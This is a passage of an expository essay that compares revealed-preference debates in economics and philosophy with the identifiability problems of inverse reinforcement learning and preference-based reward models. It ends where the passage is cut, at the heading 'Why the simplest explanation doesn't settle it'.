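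The explanation we find satisfying mentions only the simpler attitudes. Knowing that she ranks the detailed tea outcome above the detailed coffee outcome doesn't help us understand why she drank tea, even if the ranking really is in her head. Thoma concludes that economists lose nothing by treating the detailed ranking as a summary of choices. They can still use it to infer the simpler attitudes, for example by noticing that tea ranks above coffee only when there is a meeting, and they avoid claims about the mind that they can't support.

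Beck thinks this argument depends on requiring preferences to play the role of everyday desires. Functionalists needn't accept this, since they often let a scientific theory determine the role. A preference could be the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, even if she is unaware of parts of it and the part concerned with meetings does nothing on most mornings. Thoma anticipates this reply and answers that if the whole process counts as the preference, "she chose coffee because she preferred it" still explains nothing, so we may as well do without the mental state.

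The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a simpler answer. He agrees that hardly anybody ranks coffee and tea independently of the circumstances, but points out that the choices are no more detailed than the desires. The flatmate observes only that she drinks coffee one day and tea the next. If she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat, his model of her choices will fail too, and he will have to change it to account for sore throats. The detail is an idealisation on either view. For many purposes, it is enough to distinguish mornings with meetings from mornings without them.

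Hausman's reply removes some of the advantage Thoma claims for the behavioural view, but part of her argument still holds. When someone chooses tea because she wants to be calm, we explain her choice by that wish, which doesn't appear in the economist's ranking, whichever view of the ranking is right.

### Explaining a choice by a pattern

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) accepts that preferences are patterns in choices but argues that they can still explain choices. She responds to the objections that revealed preferences would have to explain themselves and that they don't give causal explanations. In her view, both objections assume a conception of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject in favour of unificationism, the view that we explain phenomena by showing how a few patterns cover many phenomena.

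Suppose a shopper always spends half her money on bread and half on cheese. We can use this rule, together with Monday's prices and her budget, to explain why she bought three loaves on Monday, and we can explain fifty other purchases in the same way. The rule and Monday's purchase are different facts, since she could have bought three loaves that day without following the rule. The argument from Robinson's circle therefore fails if the preference is a pattern across many choices and we use it to explain one of them.

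The economist Ian Little defended a similar idea in 1949, in a passage that Thoma quotes. He considered the objection that a map made entirely from market behaviour can't explain market behaviour, and answered that a map of England explains the terrain of England even though the mapmaker used only the terrain. A map can explain why a walker going north from a village comes to a river, but explaining why the river is there requires knowing about rain and rock. Asking why a shopper divides her money equally between bread and cheese is like asking why the river is there, and the rule that she divides it equally doesn't answer the question.

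Vredenburgh argues in her 2023 paper that patterns of behaviour can also be causes. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid with some empty squares. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays where it is if at least 40% of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. The cats follow the same rule. If the groups are about equal in size and everyone has the same threshold, the grid stays mixed when the threshold is below a third and becomes segregated when it is above that.

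A threshold in this model is a disposition to stay or move, with nothing assumed about feelings. Yet changing the thresholds changes whether the neighbourhoods end up segregated. Many philosophers think that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, and on that account the dispositions cause the segregation. Vredenburgh adds that a disposition can be a better explanation than a state of mind when many different states of mind would produce that disposition. For example, some dogs might move because they are afraid and others because they miss their friends, but they would share the same threshold.

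This is a convincing answer for the segregation, which is a fact about the whole grid and not about any one dog. It is less clear that the model also explains the agents' own choices, as Vredenburgh claims. Suppose a dog with a threshold of 0.4 leaves a square where 30% of its neighbours are dogs. It would have stayed if its threshold had been 0.2, but having a threshold of 0.2 just means staying in such a case. The change in the neighbourhood's composition explains why the dog moved today and not yesterday, but the threshold by itself explains very little about the move.

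### A spoonful of wasabi

The oldest objection to the behavioural view is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Beck takes an example from Thoma in which Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. An economist who looks only at what Sam did will say that he prefers eating the wasabi to leaving it, and may predict that he will do it again.

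Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi. At least two combinations of belief and preference fit this choice. He may love wasabi and have known what it was, or he may like avocado and have mistaken the wasabi for it. These lead to different predictions about whether he will eat another spoonful once he knows it is wasabi. His choice alone therefore doesn't establish his preference, and critics such as Hausman infer that the preference must be a state of mind rather than the choice itself.

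The objection seldom comes up in the theory of demand because economists there usually assume that shoppers know what they are buying. Elsewhere they can't assume this. In models of choice under uncertainty, they typically represent a person by two functions, one for how much she values each outcome and one for how likely she thinks it is. As Beck points out, her utilities alone don't determine her choices in such a model, as they would if they simply recorded those choices.

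Sen made a related objection in the 1970s. The word "preference" can mean what someone chooses or what she thinks would be better for her. An economist who unknowingly uses both meanings will seem to prove that people always pursue their own interest, because whatever they choose is what they prefer and whatever they prefer is good for them. The same reasoning would imply that the man who drinks two glasses of milk to avoid insulting his Bedouin hosts loves milk.

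Hausman agrees that the two meanings are different but thinks economists need neither. Somebody can prefer one party to win an election while rightly believing that the result won't affect her, so a preference isn't a judgement about her own good. In Hausman's account, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning that it compares options on everything that matters to the person in choosing, such as pleasure, duty, politeness and habit. It leaves out only her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

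### Outcomes that nobody can choose

Games present a further difficulty for the behavioural view, because players care about outcomes they never get to choose between. Suppose Ann and Bob are going out to dinner. Ann can book an Italian restaurant or leave the decision to Bob, who will then pick either a Thai or an Indian one. To work out what Ann should do, a game theorist needs to know how she ranks all three restaurants and what she expects Bob to pick. But Ann never chooses between Thai and Indian. If her preferences were only the choices she actually makes, she would have no preference between the two, and the theorist could not write down the game.

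Her actual choice also reveals little. If she leaves the decision to Bob, she may prefer Thai food to Italian and expect him to pick Thai, or she may prefer Indian to Italian and expect him to pick Indian. An observer who sees them enter the Thai restaurant still can't tell whether she got what she wanted.

Defenders of the behavioural view can answer that a preference concerns what a person would choose if she had the opportunity. On this view, Ann prefers Thai food to Indian if she would choose it when deciding by herself. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about a choice, not a choice itself, and that if the prediction is true now, some fact about Ann now must make it true. He describes this fact as a disposition to choose Thai food if she believed she could have either, and he counts a disposition that depends on belief as a mental state.

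The answer also doesn't cover every outcome. Ann might care how the decision came about, and be especially pleased if Bob picked the Thai restaurant without prompting. Nobody can offer her that option, because if she chose it, Bob wouldn't have picked the restaurant unprompted. She could say how she ranks this outcome, and she might show pleasure when it happened. She might also choose between actions that make it more or less likely, but to learn her ranking from those choices, an observer would need to know how likely she thought each action made it.

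### Evidence and what it is evidence of

Even if choices were the only evidence economists had, their theories could still be about more than choices. Dietrich and List compare preferences with electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists take to be real although nobody observes them directly. An archaeologist uses broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. The linguist Noam Chomsky noticed that children learning to speak hardly ever make certain mistakes that would be possible if they were learning by trial and error. He took this as evidence of unobserved structures in the mind.

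Dietrich and List add that what scientists can observe changes over time, as it did with the invention of better microscopes. So there is no reason to rule out in advance that economists could use questionnaires, facial expressions or brain scans. They think Gul and Pesendorfer are wrong to infer what exists from what we can observe.

The comparison with physics refutes the general principle that a theory can't be about anything beyond its evidence, but it doesn't show that preferences are as well established as electrons. Physicists believe in electrons partly because very different experiments give the same value for the electron's charge. The nearest equivalent for utility would be agreement between choices and a measure that doesn't use choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues looked for such agreement between choices among gambles and direct judgements of improvement, but the result was uncertain.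 Unlike the electron's charge, people's rankings also often change with how the options are described.

### Beliefs in the description of options

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists can't ignore beliefs but argues that they can confine beliefs to the description of the options. On this account, the option Sam chose was eating what he took to be avocado, rather than eating wasabi. His choice therefore reveals a preference for eating what he thinks is avocado, and that preference is still only a pattern in his choices.

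Beck reports that Thoma places two conditions on such descriptions. They must fit what the person believes about her options, provided her beliefs don't contradict one another. They must also include any feature that affects her choice, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. The meeting belongs in the description of Thoma's tea because she would have drunk coffee if she had thought there was no meeting. The colour of the kettle would belong only if it affected her choice.

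Guala had already considered a reply of this kind and thought it self-defeating, because revealed preference theorists had wanted to avoid psychological concepts and the reply uses one. This is a good objection to Samuelson's early programme and to Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence. It is weaker against Thoma, who never proposed to avoid all psychological concepts. She wants economists to be able to ignore what motivates people, and a belief that a paste is avocado isn't a motive for eating it.

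Beck's own objection is that the second condition reintroduces motives. The meeting affects her choice and the colour of the kettle doesn't, and the obvious explanation is that she cares about being calm in meetings and doesn't care about kettles. Other philosophers, such as Roberto Fumagalli, already recommend including whatever features a person's preferences respond to. Beck argues that Thoma's rule picks out exactly the same features and only avoids the word "preference".

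The objection shows that the features are the same, but not that an economist must know about motives to find them. The flatmate could tell Thoma that her meeting has been cancelled and see whether she goes back to coffee. He could paint the kettle and see that her choice doesn't change. He would then know which features to include without any opinion about why they matter. If the two rules differ only in wording, this supports Beck's wording no more than Thoma's.

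It is harder to find out what somebody believes without assuming anything about what she wants. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, we can infer that he didn't know what it was if we assume that he dislikes wasabi, but not if we assume that he loves it. An observer could ask him, but to trust the answer she must assume that Sam wants to tell the truth. Hausman therefore thinks that behavioural theorists rely on mental preferences whenever they attribute beliefs. Thoma could answer that economists take beliefs as given and needn't explain how anyone discovers them, much as they leave it to chemists to find out what is in a bottle of wine. This answer is reasonable when the shopper can read the label, but weaker in games, where the players' beliefs about each other are often the main thing in dispute.

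### Changing one choice and leaving the rest alone

Beck also argues against the idea that choices can play the causal role of preferences. On a common account of causation, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second too. Beck applies this account to someone who chooses coffee over tea. By the independence axiom, if she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails to the same toss with tea instead of coffee. Some economists and philosophers read the axiom causally, so that her preference between the drinks determines her preference between the tosses.

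Suppose that a preference is just a choice. Changing her preference between the drinks would then mean changing that choice while leaving everything that led to it the same, for example by jogging her arm so that she picks up the tea. Nobody would expect her to bet on tea as a result, because she still likes coffee better, and whatever made her reach for coffee will also make her bet on it. But if something had changed her taste for coffee, both her choice of drink and her bet would have changed. So the causal claim makes sense only if it is about something that leads to both choices.

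A defender of the dispositional view can accept all this. Jogging someone's arm doesn't change her disposition to choose coffee, so on Vredenburgh's account it doesn't change her preference either. Changing the disposition would require changing whatever in her produces it. Beck responds that this position is no longer clearly different from functionalism, which is a form of the mental-state view.

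Guala instead holds that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, and that very different things can underlie them. Economists attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots as well as to people, and the same disposition may come from a vote, an instinct or a program. The disposition explains why someone with different beliefs would have behaved differently, so it is more than behaviour, but it needn't be a human state of mind. Hausman has accepted the part of this criticism that concerns generality, and now says that his account covers only human preferences.

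Beck uses one of Guala's examples to show what we lose if we look only at behaviour. Tony and Vince both refuse to contribute to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to take place but thinks nobody else will give, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours started to give and Tony found out, he would probably join them, while Vince would not. We can predict this because Tony is sorry there will be no fair.

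An economist with a behavioural view can describe the difference by saying that Tony contributes when he expects others to and Vince never does. According to Beck, she can't easily explain why Tony's regret should be evidence of this difference before either man has had a chance to act differently. She might answer that people who express regret about such things have usually contributed when others did, so one kind of behaviour is a sign of the other. That inference is legitimate, but she can't make it if she accepts Gul and Pesendorfer's rule that only choices count as evidence.

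### The remaining disagreement

After these concessions, the two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Thoma accepts that choices reveal preferences only when we know something about beliefs. Hausman accepts that economists needn't say how people arrive at their preferences. The philosopher Erik Angner had objected that no one could weigh every consideration for every pair of options, and that economists don't describe people as doing so. Hausman answered that a total evaluation needn't be careful and may rest on a whim. It is total because nothing else, apart from beliefs and constraints, affects the choice.

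Beck gives a case that he thinks still separates the views. Suppose we observe Thoma only on mornings when she has no meeting, and so only see her drink coffee. A utility function that ranks coffee above tea on every morning is an adequate record of these choices, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produced them, because that mechanism would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. Beck concludes that a utility function is more informative when it represents a state of mind, since it then rules out some of the mechanisms that could have produced the choices.

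This separates the mental-state view from the view that preferences are patterns in actual choices, but not from the view that they are patterns in what a person would choose. On that last view, the function is still wrong about Thoma, since she would choose tea if she had a meeting. Most defenders of the behavioural view now include hypothetical choices, partly because people never face most of the options economists want to rank.

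The views do differ when two accounts agree about every choice, actual and hypothetical. On one account, Sen's dinner guest leaves the last apple because she wouldn't enjoy it. On another, she wants it but holds back. If the accounts never differ about what she would take from any menu, Gul and Pesendorfer have to say that they are the same account. Hausman's total evaluation doesn't distinguish them either, because it includes politeness along with appetite. To distinguish them, we need the simpler attitudes that Thoma's flatmate used, such as a liking for apples and a wish to be polite. These are states of mind, and neither Thoma nor Hausman claims that an economist's preference relation describes them.

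### Predicting new choices from old ones

Economists often answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that a utility function fitted to some of a person's choices can predict others. This avoids circular inference as long as the predicted choices weren't used to fit the function. For instance, the shopper's purchases of (3, 1) and (1, 3) limited how much bread she would buy next if she satisfied GARP, but she was free to exceed that limit.

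A successful prediction doesn't show that a preference caused the choice. People can predict storms from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause them. Likewise, an economist who fitted a utility function to last year's sales totals for Becker's crowd of random shoppers would predict this year's totals very well, even though none of the shoppers has the preference the function describes.

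Predictions are more informative about causes when the new situation differs from the old ones in a way that matters to the person. Consider Thoma's drinks again, and suppose that somebody buys decaffeinated coffee for the house. The detailed ranking that her flatmate built from her past choices contains coffee and tea on various kinds of mornings, but no decaf, so by itself it doesn't predict anything about the new drink. If he knows that she likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm in meetings, he can predict that she will drink decaf before the next one. For example, say that the taste of coffee is worth 3 to her, and that calm nerves are worth 5 on a day with a meeting and nothing otherwise:

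| | Coffee | Tea | Decaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Meeting | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The numbers are arbitrary, but the prediction that she drinks decaf before a meeting holds for any positive values. It does depend on assumptions, such as that decaf tastes the same to her and that she believes it has no caffeine. Similarly, a voter's past votes help predict how she will choose between two new candidates only if we have some idea of what she liked about the old ones.

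Her past choices also fit a different motive. Perhaps she once drank tea before a very successful meeting and has drunk it for luck ever since. If so, the flatmate should expect her to ignore the decaf. Both motives explain every cup she has drunk so far, but they imply different choices next time, so neither merely restates her choices. He could wait and see what she does, or ask her today. Her answer might be wrong, since people sometimes misjudge their own motives, but he could check it later by seeing whether she drinks the decaf.

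## Learning a reward function from behaviour assumed to be rational

Once the flatmate knew what Thoma wanted from her drinks, he could predict what she would do about decaf, though none of her earlier choices had involved it. Machine learning researchers want programs to do something similar. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that a programmer assigns to what happens. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers the reward function that a person seems to maximise from a record of their behaviour supplied by the programmer. The reward function is the counterpart of a utility function for someone who acts repeatedly over time.

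Researchers try to infer rewards from behaviour because it is often hard to write down a reward for a task, such as scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better by the researchers' measure. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In Denmark, the tax on new cars has long been very high, so past sales are a poor guide to what would happen if the government cut it. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want and used this to simulate other taxes.

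### Zero reward for everything

Suppose a woman spends every hour either at home or at a café. In each of these two states she has two actions, to stay or to walk to the other place. Her policy gives her action in each state, or the probability of each action if she doesn't always do the same thing. She discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = ½ per hour, so a reward in the next hour counts half as much as the same reward now, a reward in the hour after that counts a quarter as much, and so on. She is rational if her policy maximises her total discounted reward.

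An observer sees that she always walks from home to the café and then stays there. In Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the question is which rewards would make such a policy optimal. In the simplest case, rewards depend only on the state. Let *R* be the list of rewards, *P* the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under her policy, and *P*ₐ the same table if she took some other action *a*. The value of a state is the discounted total she can expect from it, and the list of values is (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action,

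(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

This means that the states her policy leads to are at least as valuable, on average, as those she would reach by doing something else for an hour. In the example, her policy always takes her to the café, and the alternative takes her home. The value of being at the café is twice its hourly reward, and the value of being at home is the reward for an hour at home plus the reward for an hour at the café. The condition therefore holds exactly when the reward for an hour at the café is at least as large as the reward for an hour at home.

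A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition for any policy because it makes both sides zero. The assumption that people want more goods excludes constant utility functions, but it doesn't help here because the café and home aren't different amounts of the same good. Ng and Russell instead looked for the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10, their method gives 10 to the café and −10 to home, even if she only slightly prefers the café.

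### Potential shaping

Excluding constant rewards still leaves many others. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) describes a large family of changes that never affect which policy is best. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. If an action takes her from *s* to *s*′, change the reward to

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

She now gains the discounted potential of the state she enters and loses the potential of the state she leaves. Over a long sequence of actions, each gain cancels the next loss, and only the loss for the starting state remains. Every plan from the same starting state therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the same plan remains best.

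To see how different two such rewards can look, let rewards depend on actions too. Suppose that walking costs her 1 and an hour at the café is worth 5. If home has a potential of 0 and the café has a potential of 10, we get:

| State | Action | *R* | *R*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home | Walk to the café | −1 | 4 |
| Café | Stay | 5 | 0 |
| Café | Walk home | −1 | −11 |

Under both rewards, going to the café at once is worth 4 to her, and waiting an hour first is worth 2. Once she is there, staying is worth 9 more than walking home and coming back. So *R* and *R*′ lead to the same behaviour, but they suggest different motives. With *R* she enjoys being at the café, whereas with *R*′ she enjoys setting out for it, gets nothing from being there and hates to leave.

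Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that these changes and multiplication by a positive number are the only ones guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, unless we know more about the environment.

### Choosing the better option more often

Real people don't always take the best option, so most recent methods assume that they take better options more often. If *u* is utility and β is a positive number called the precision, the probability of choosing A over B is

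1 / (1 + exp(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

When the precision is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and when it is high, they almost always choose the better one. Economists call this the logit model. For choices between two options, it is also called the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains how the model is used to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to the comparisons, and developers train the language model to produce answers with a high reward.

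If a person is assumed to choose perfectly rationally, any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every option. Assuming that her choices are noisy solves this problem. She would then choose each of two equally valued options half the time, so a record in which she doesn't is evidence against zero reward.

But the choices still don't determine how large the differences in utility are. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) is about 1. The utility gap is about 1 if the precision β is 1, but about 10 if β is 0.1. We therefore can't distinguish a strong preference acted on carelessly from a weak one acted on carefully, so researchers set the scale themselves. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model partly by setting the scale of the noise to one. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires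 the weights in a person's reward to add up to one, because otherwise multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number would leave every probability unchanged.

The zero point is arbitrary too. When people only compare answers to the same question, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to that question doesn't change any prediction. So a score of 5 for a recipe and 3 for some tax advice is not evidence that the recipe is the better answer. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

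Her choices do determine the ratios of the gaps, if the model is right. Suppose she also chooses B over C 88% of the time. At a precision of 1 that gap is 2, and at any other precision it is still twice the gap between A and B. The model then predicts that she will choose A over C 95% of the time, and this prediction could be false. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones for this reason. Somebody who always chose the better option would reveal only the order of A, B and C.

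However, they warn that this depends heavily on the form of the noise. If she chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, the utility gap between B and C is about eleven times the gap between A and B in the logit model, but only about nine times if the noise follows a normal distribution. Both models predict that she will choose A over C more than 99% of the time, so it would take a very large number of choices to tell them apart.

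The two fields also explain the noise differently. Economists usually suppose that a person always does what she most wants, but that her wants shift with passing moods the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers often suppose that the agent chooses at random and gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with suitable settings the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, so no one could tell from any record of choices which is right. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about unpredictability for its own sake, but this is a judgement about psychology rather than a finding from the data.

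### A reward that predicts no change

The noisy model rules out zero reward but not potential shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on differences between the values of the actions available in the same state, and shaping changes all of these values by the same amount. For example, with a precision of 1, both *R* and *R*′ predict that when she is at home, she will set out for the café about 87% of the time.

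A theorem in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the full extent of the problem. Even if we know exactly how often she takes each action in each state, we can choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so her behaviour supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, and *n* remain free. In the café example, two numbers have to determine four rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, so a richer description of the world doesn't remove the problem.

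One reward function that fits is the logarithm of the observed choice frequencies. If she walks to the café 87% of the time and stays at home 13%, we can set the rewards at ln 0.87 and ln 0.13, or about −0.14 and −2.04, and set the rewards for her choices at the café the same way. This fits her behaviour perfectly because it only restates the observed frequencies as logarithms. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator.

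Now suppose the café closes for repairs, and she knows that if she sets out she will find the door locked and end up at home again. Both actions lead to the same future, so only their immediate rewards matter:

| Reward | Sets out when the café is open | Sets out when it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 87% | 27% |
| *R*′ | 87% | 98% |
| Logarithm of frequencies | 87% | 87% |

*R*′ gives the wrong answer because it rewards her for setting out instead of for arriving. If she earned the extra 5 only on arrival, the shaping formula would give the right answer here too. But as long as everyone who set out arrived, the record couldn't show whether setting out or arriving earned the reward. The logarithm has a more general defect. It gives every state the same value, so she has no reason to care where her actions lead, and it predicts that she will go on exactly as before in any environment.

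Good predictions in the old environment are therefore weak evidence that a reward is right. Rawat and Rust mention a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes outside its training data. Rewards that differ by shaping would have produced equally accurate predictions, but could lead to different predictions about what the drivers would do if a bridge closed.

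### Watching the same person in another environment

We can solve the problem by also watching her when the café is closed. If she sets out 27% of the time, then at a precision of 1 walking is worth 1 less to her than staying at home. We can then use her behaviour when the café is open to work out the other rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are generally enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Two discount rates can also be enough. Someone with the same rewards who cared only about the present hour would set out for the open café 27% of the time, which would also distinguish *R* from *R*′.

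The theorem assumes that we know the precision and the discount rates, and that the reward is the same in both environments. If the closure annoys her, or the person who ignores the future also dislikes coffee, we will infer the wrong reward from the comparison. Cao and colleagues add that when the environments are too similar, small errors in the observed frequencies produce large errors in the inferred reward.

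Watching people in many environments may also be expensive. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have a program choose which environments to use. The program first goes through all the available environments to get a reasonable estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations wherever these would most reduce its uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, and the rate in this bound doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

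Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a different lack of data: no single person visits every state. They combine data from many people in one environment and assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of a few shared components. A program can then estimate a person's reward for a state she has never visited, as long as others have visited it, and in their experiments it recovered such rewards. But the estimate for such a state comes entirely from other people's behaviour and the mixture assumption, so a person with an unusual taste might never reveal it.

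### Assumptions that fix the reward

With only one environment, researchers have to assume something about the reward. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, called an anchor. If we know that staying at home is worth 0 and walking home from the café is worth −1, the woman's behaviour determines the other two rewards. If we wrongly assume that walking home is worth 0, we will conclude that walking to the café is worth −1.5 and an hour there is worth 5.5. These rewards fit her observed behaviour perfectly, but they predict that she will set out for the closed café 18% of the time instead of 27%.

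Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any time. The researchers assumed that quitting brings a reader nothing, now or later, and inferred how much readers valued each episode. In simulations of other ways to charge, making weaker episodes free kept people reading and could increase later purchases.

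Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. This excludes *R*′, under which walking from home is worth more than staying there. Fu and colleagues used this assumption in 2018 to train a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, a program that had learned to imitate the original movements failed completely, while one that had learned a separate reward developed a new way to crawl. Their proof also requires that each action always have the same result. The state-only assumption would be false for the woman, because walking itself lowers her reward, and it would exclude *R* along with *R*′.

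One can also prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the choice by assuming, for example, that most rewards are zero. This assumption is plausible for a robot that receives a reward only when it completes a task. In the café example it would favour *R*′, which has two nonzero rewards, over *R*, which has three.

To use any of these methods, researchers also need to know what the person believes about the effects of her actions. They usually assume that her beliefs are accurate and estimate the effects from data. Sometimes they can instead take the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and used the direction of serves to infer what servers believed about their chances. As with Sam and the wasabi, the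 researchers could infer the belief only because they had assumed the desire.

When several agents respond to one another, a single pair of policies may not be enough to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims only for a reward that leads a player to respond to the other player roughly as they would under the true reward.

### How much of the reward one needs to know

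Whether this remaining uncertainty matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues compare the rewards that a source of data can't distinguish with those that a given use doesn't need to distinguish. A robot that only has to decide when to take the woman to the open café can use *R* or *R*′, since both lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that almost any of the usual sources is good enough for finding the best policy in the environment the data came from.

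Comparisons without noise are the exception. If we know only that she prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether to give her B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would settle this, and so would noisy comparisons if the logit model is right.

Some predictions about new conditions are also safe. Suppose the café improves its coffee, and this is known to add 2 to the reward for each hour there. With 2 added to both, *R* and *R*′ still differ only by shaping, so they predict the same response. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that economists can answer a class of such questions without knowing the exact reward. The question of what she would do if the café closed isn't in that class, because closing it changes where her actions lead.

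Skalse and colleagues prove that this second kind of change can leave the value of an action undetermined if rewards depend on what happens after it. Suppose it rains on half of her walks, and she has to decide whether to go before she knows the weather. A reward of 4 for every walk fits her behaviour as well as 10 for a dry walk and −2 for a wet one. In a town where it always rains, a walk is worth 4 to her on the first account and −2 on the second. Any other pair of rewards that averages 4 fits equally well, so a walk there could have any value at all. They prove that this is possible for every action whose effects differ between the two environments, however slightly. When the difference is slight, though, only enormous rewards would change the prediction much. An observer who can put a reasonable limit on how much anyone minds getting wet can therefore still predict her behaviour in a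 town with a little more rain.

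## Telling a person's mistakes from a person's values

A woman who walks to the café every morning may wish she didn't. Methods for learning rewards usually assume that people do what they most want, apart from random mistakes. But many mistakes aren't random: people repeatedly misjudge probabilities in the same direction and give in to the same temptations. An observer who takes such a habit for a preference gets the person's values wrong, and watching for longer only makes the observer more confident in the error.

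Suppose somebody vows on Monday to eat no cake, then eats a slice on Tuesday. Most of us would say she wanted to diet and gave in. To make this explanation exact, suppose the cake gives her 6 units of pleasure on the day she eats it and does her 10 units of harm the day after. She counts anything *d* days away at 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. On Monday, Tuesday's pleasure counts as 6/2 = 3 and Wednesday's harm as 10/3, or about 3.3, so she decides against the cake. On Tuesday, the pleasure counts as 6 and the harm as only 10/2 = 5, so she eats it. Without discounting, the slice leaves her 4 units worse off.

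A less charitable friend might say that she simply likes cake more than she minds its effects, and also likes making vows.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is the person's reward function, *R*. The other is her planner, *p*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including her biases and false beliefs. Let π be her policy, here meaning what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward fit her if

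*p*(*R*) = π

In the usual account of the dieter, the planner discounts hyperbolically and the reward is 6 for the cake and −10 for its effect on her health. Three other pairs fit the vow and the cake equally well. In each of them, making no vow and leaving the cake both have a reward of 0:

| Planner | Reward for vowing | Reward for eating the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 1 |
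| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | −1 |
| Routine: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

These pairs call for different kinds of help. A program that serves her should buy more cake if she is rational and keep cake away from her if she is perverse. If she follows a routine, nothing the program does matters to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour π. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. A reward for losing her keys would therefore fit the dieter's behaviour too. They also show that if a planner *p* and a reward *R* fit her behaviour, so do −*R* and a planner that treats each reward as *p* would treat its negative, since the two minus signs cancel. The assumption of noisy choice had ruled out a reward of zero for everything, but without that assumption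 a zero reward fits again.

Watching the same person in another environment doesn't help here, though it can settle much of the ambiguity about a rational person's reward. If the dieter also buys a fridge with a time lock, we would naturally take this as a sign that she wants protection from temptation, but the purchase also fits a rational planner with an added reward for locking fridges, or a perverse planner with a penalty for it. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't tell him anything new.

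The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a program does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. For example, suppose a program must give the dieter either cake or fruit, one worth 1 to her and the other −1. Picking one may lose her 2 units compared with the right choice, while tossing a coin loses her 1 unit on average whichever she values, and no method guarantees a smaller loss.

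### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

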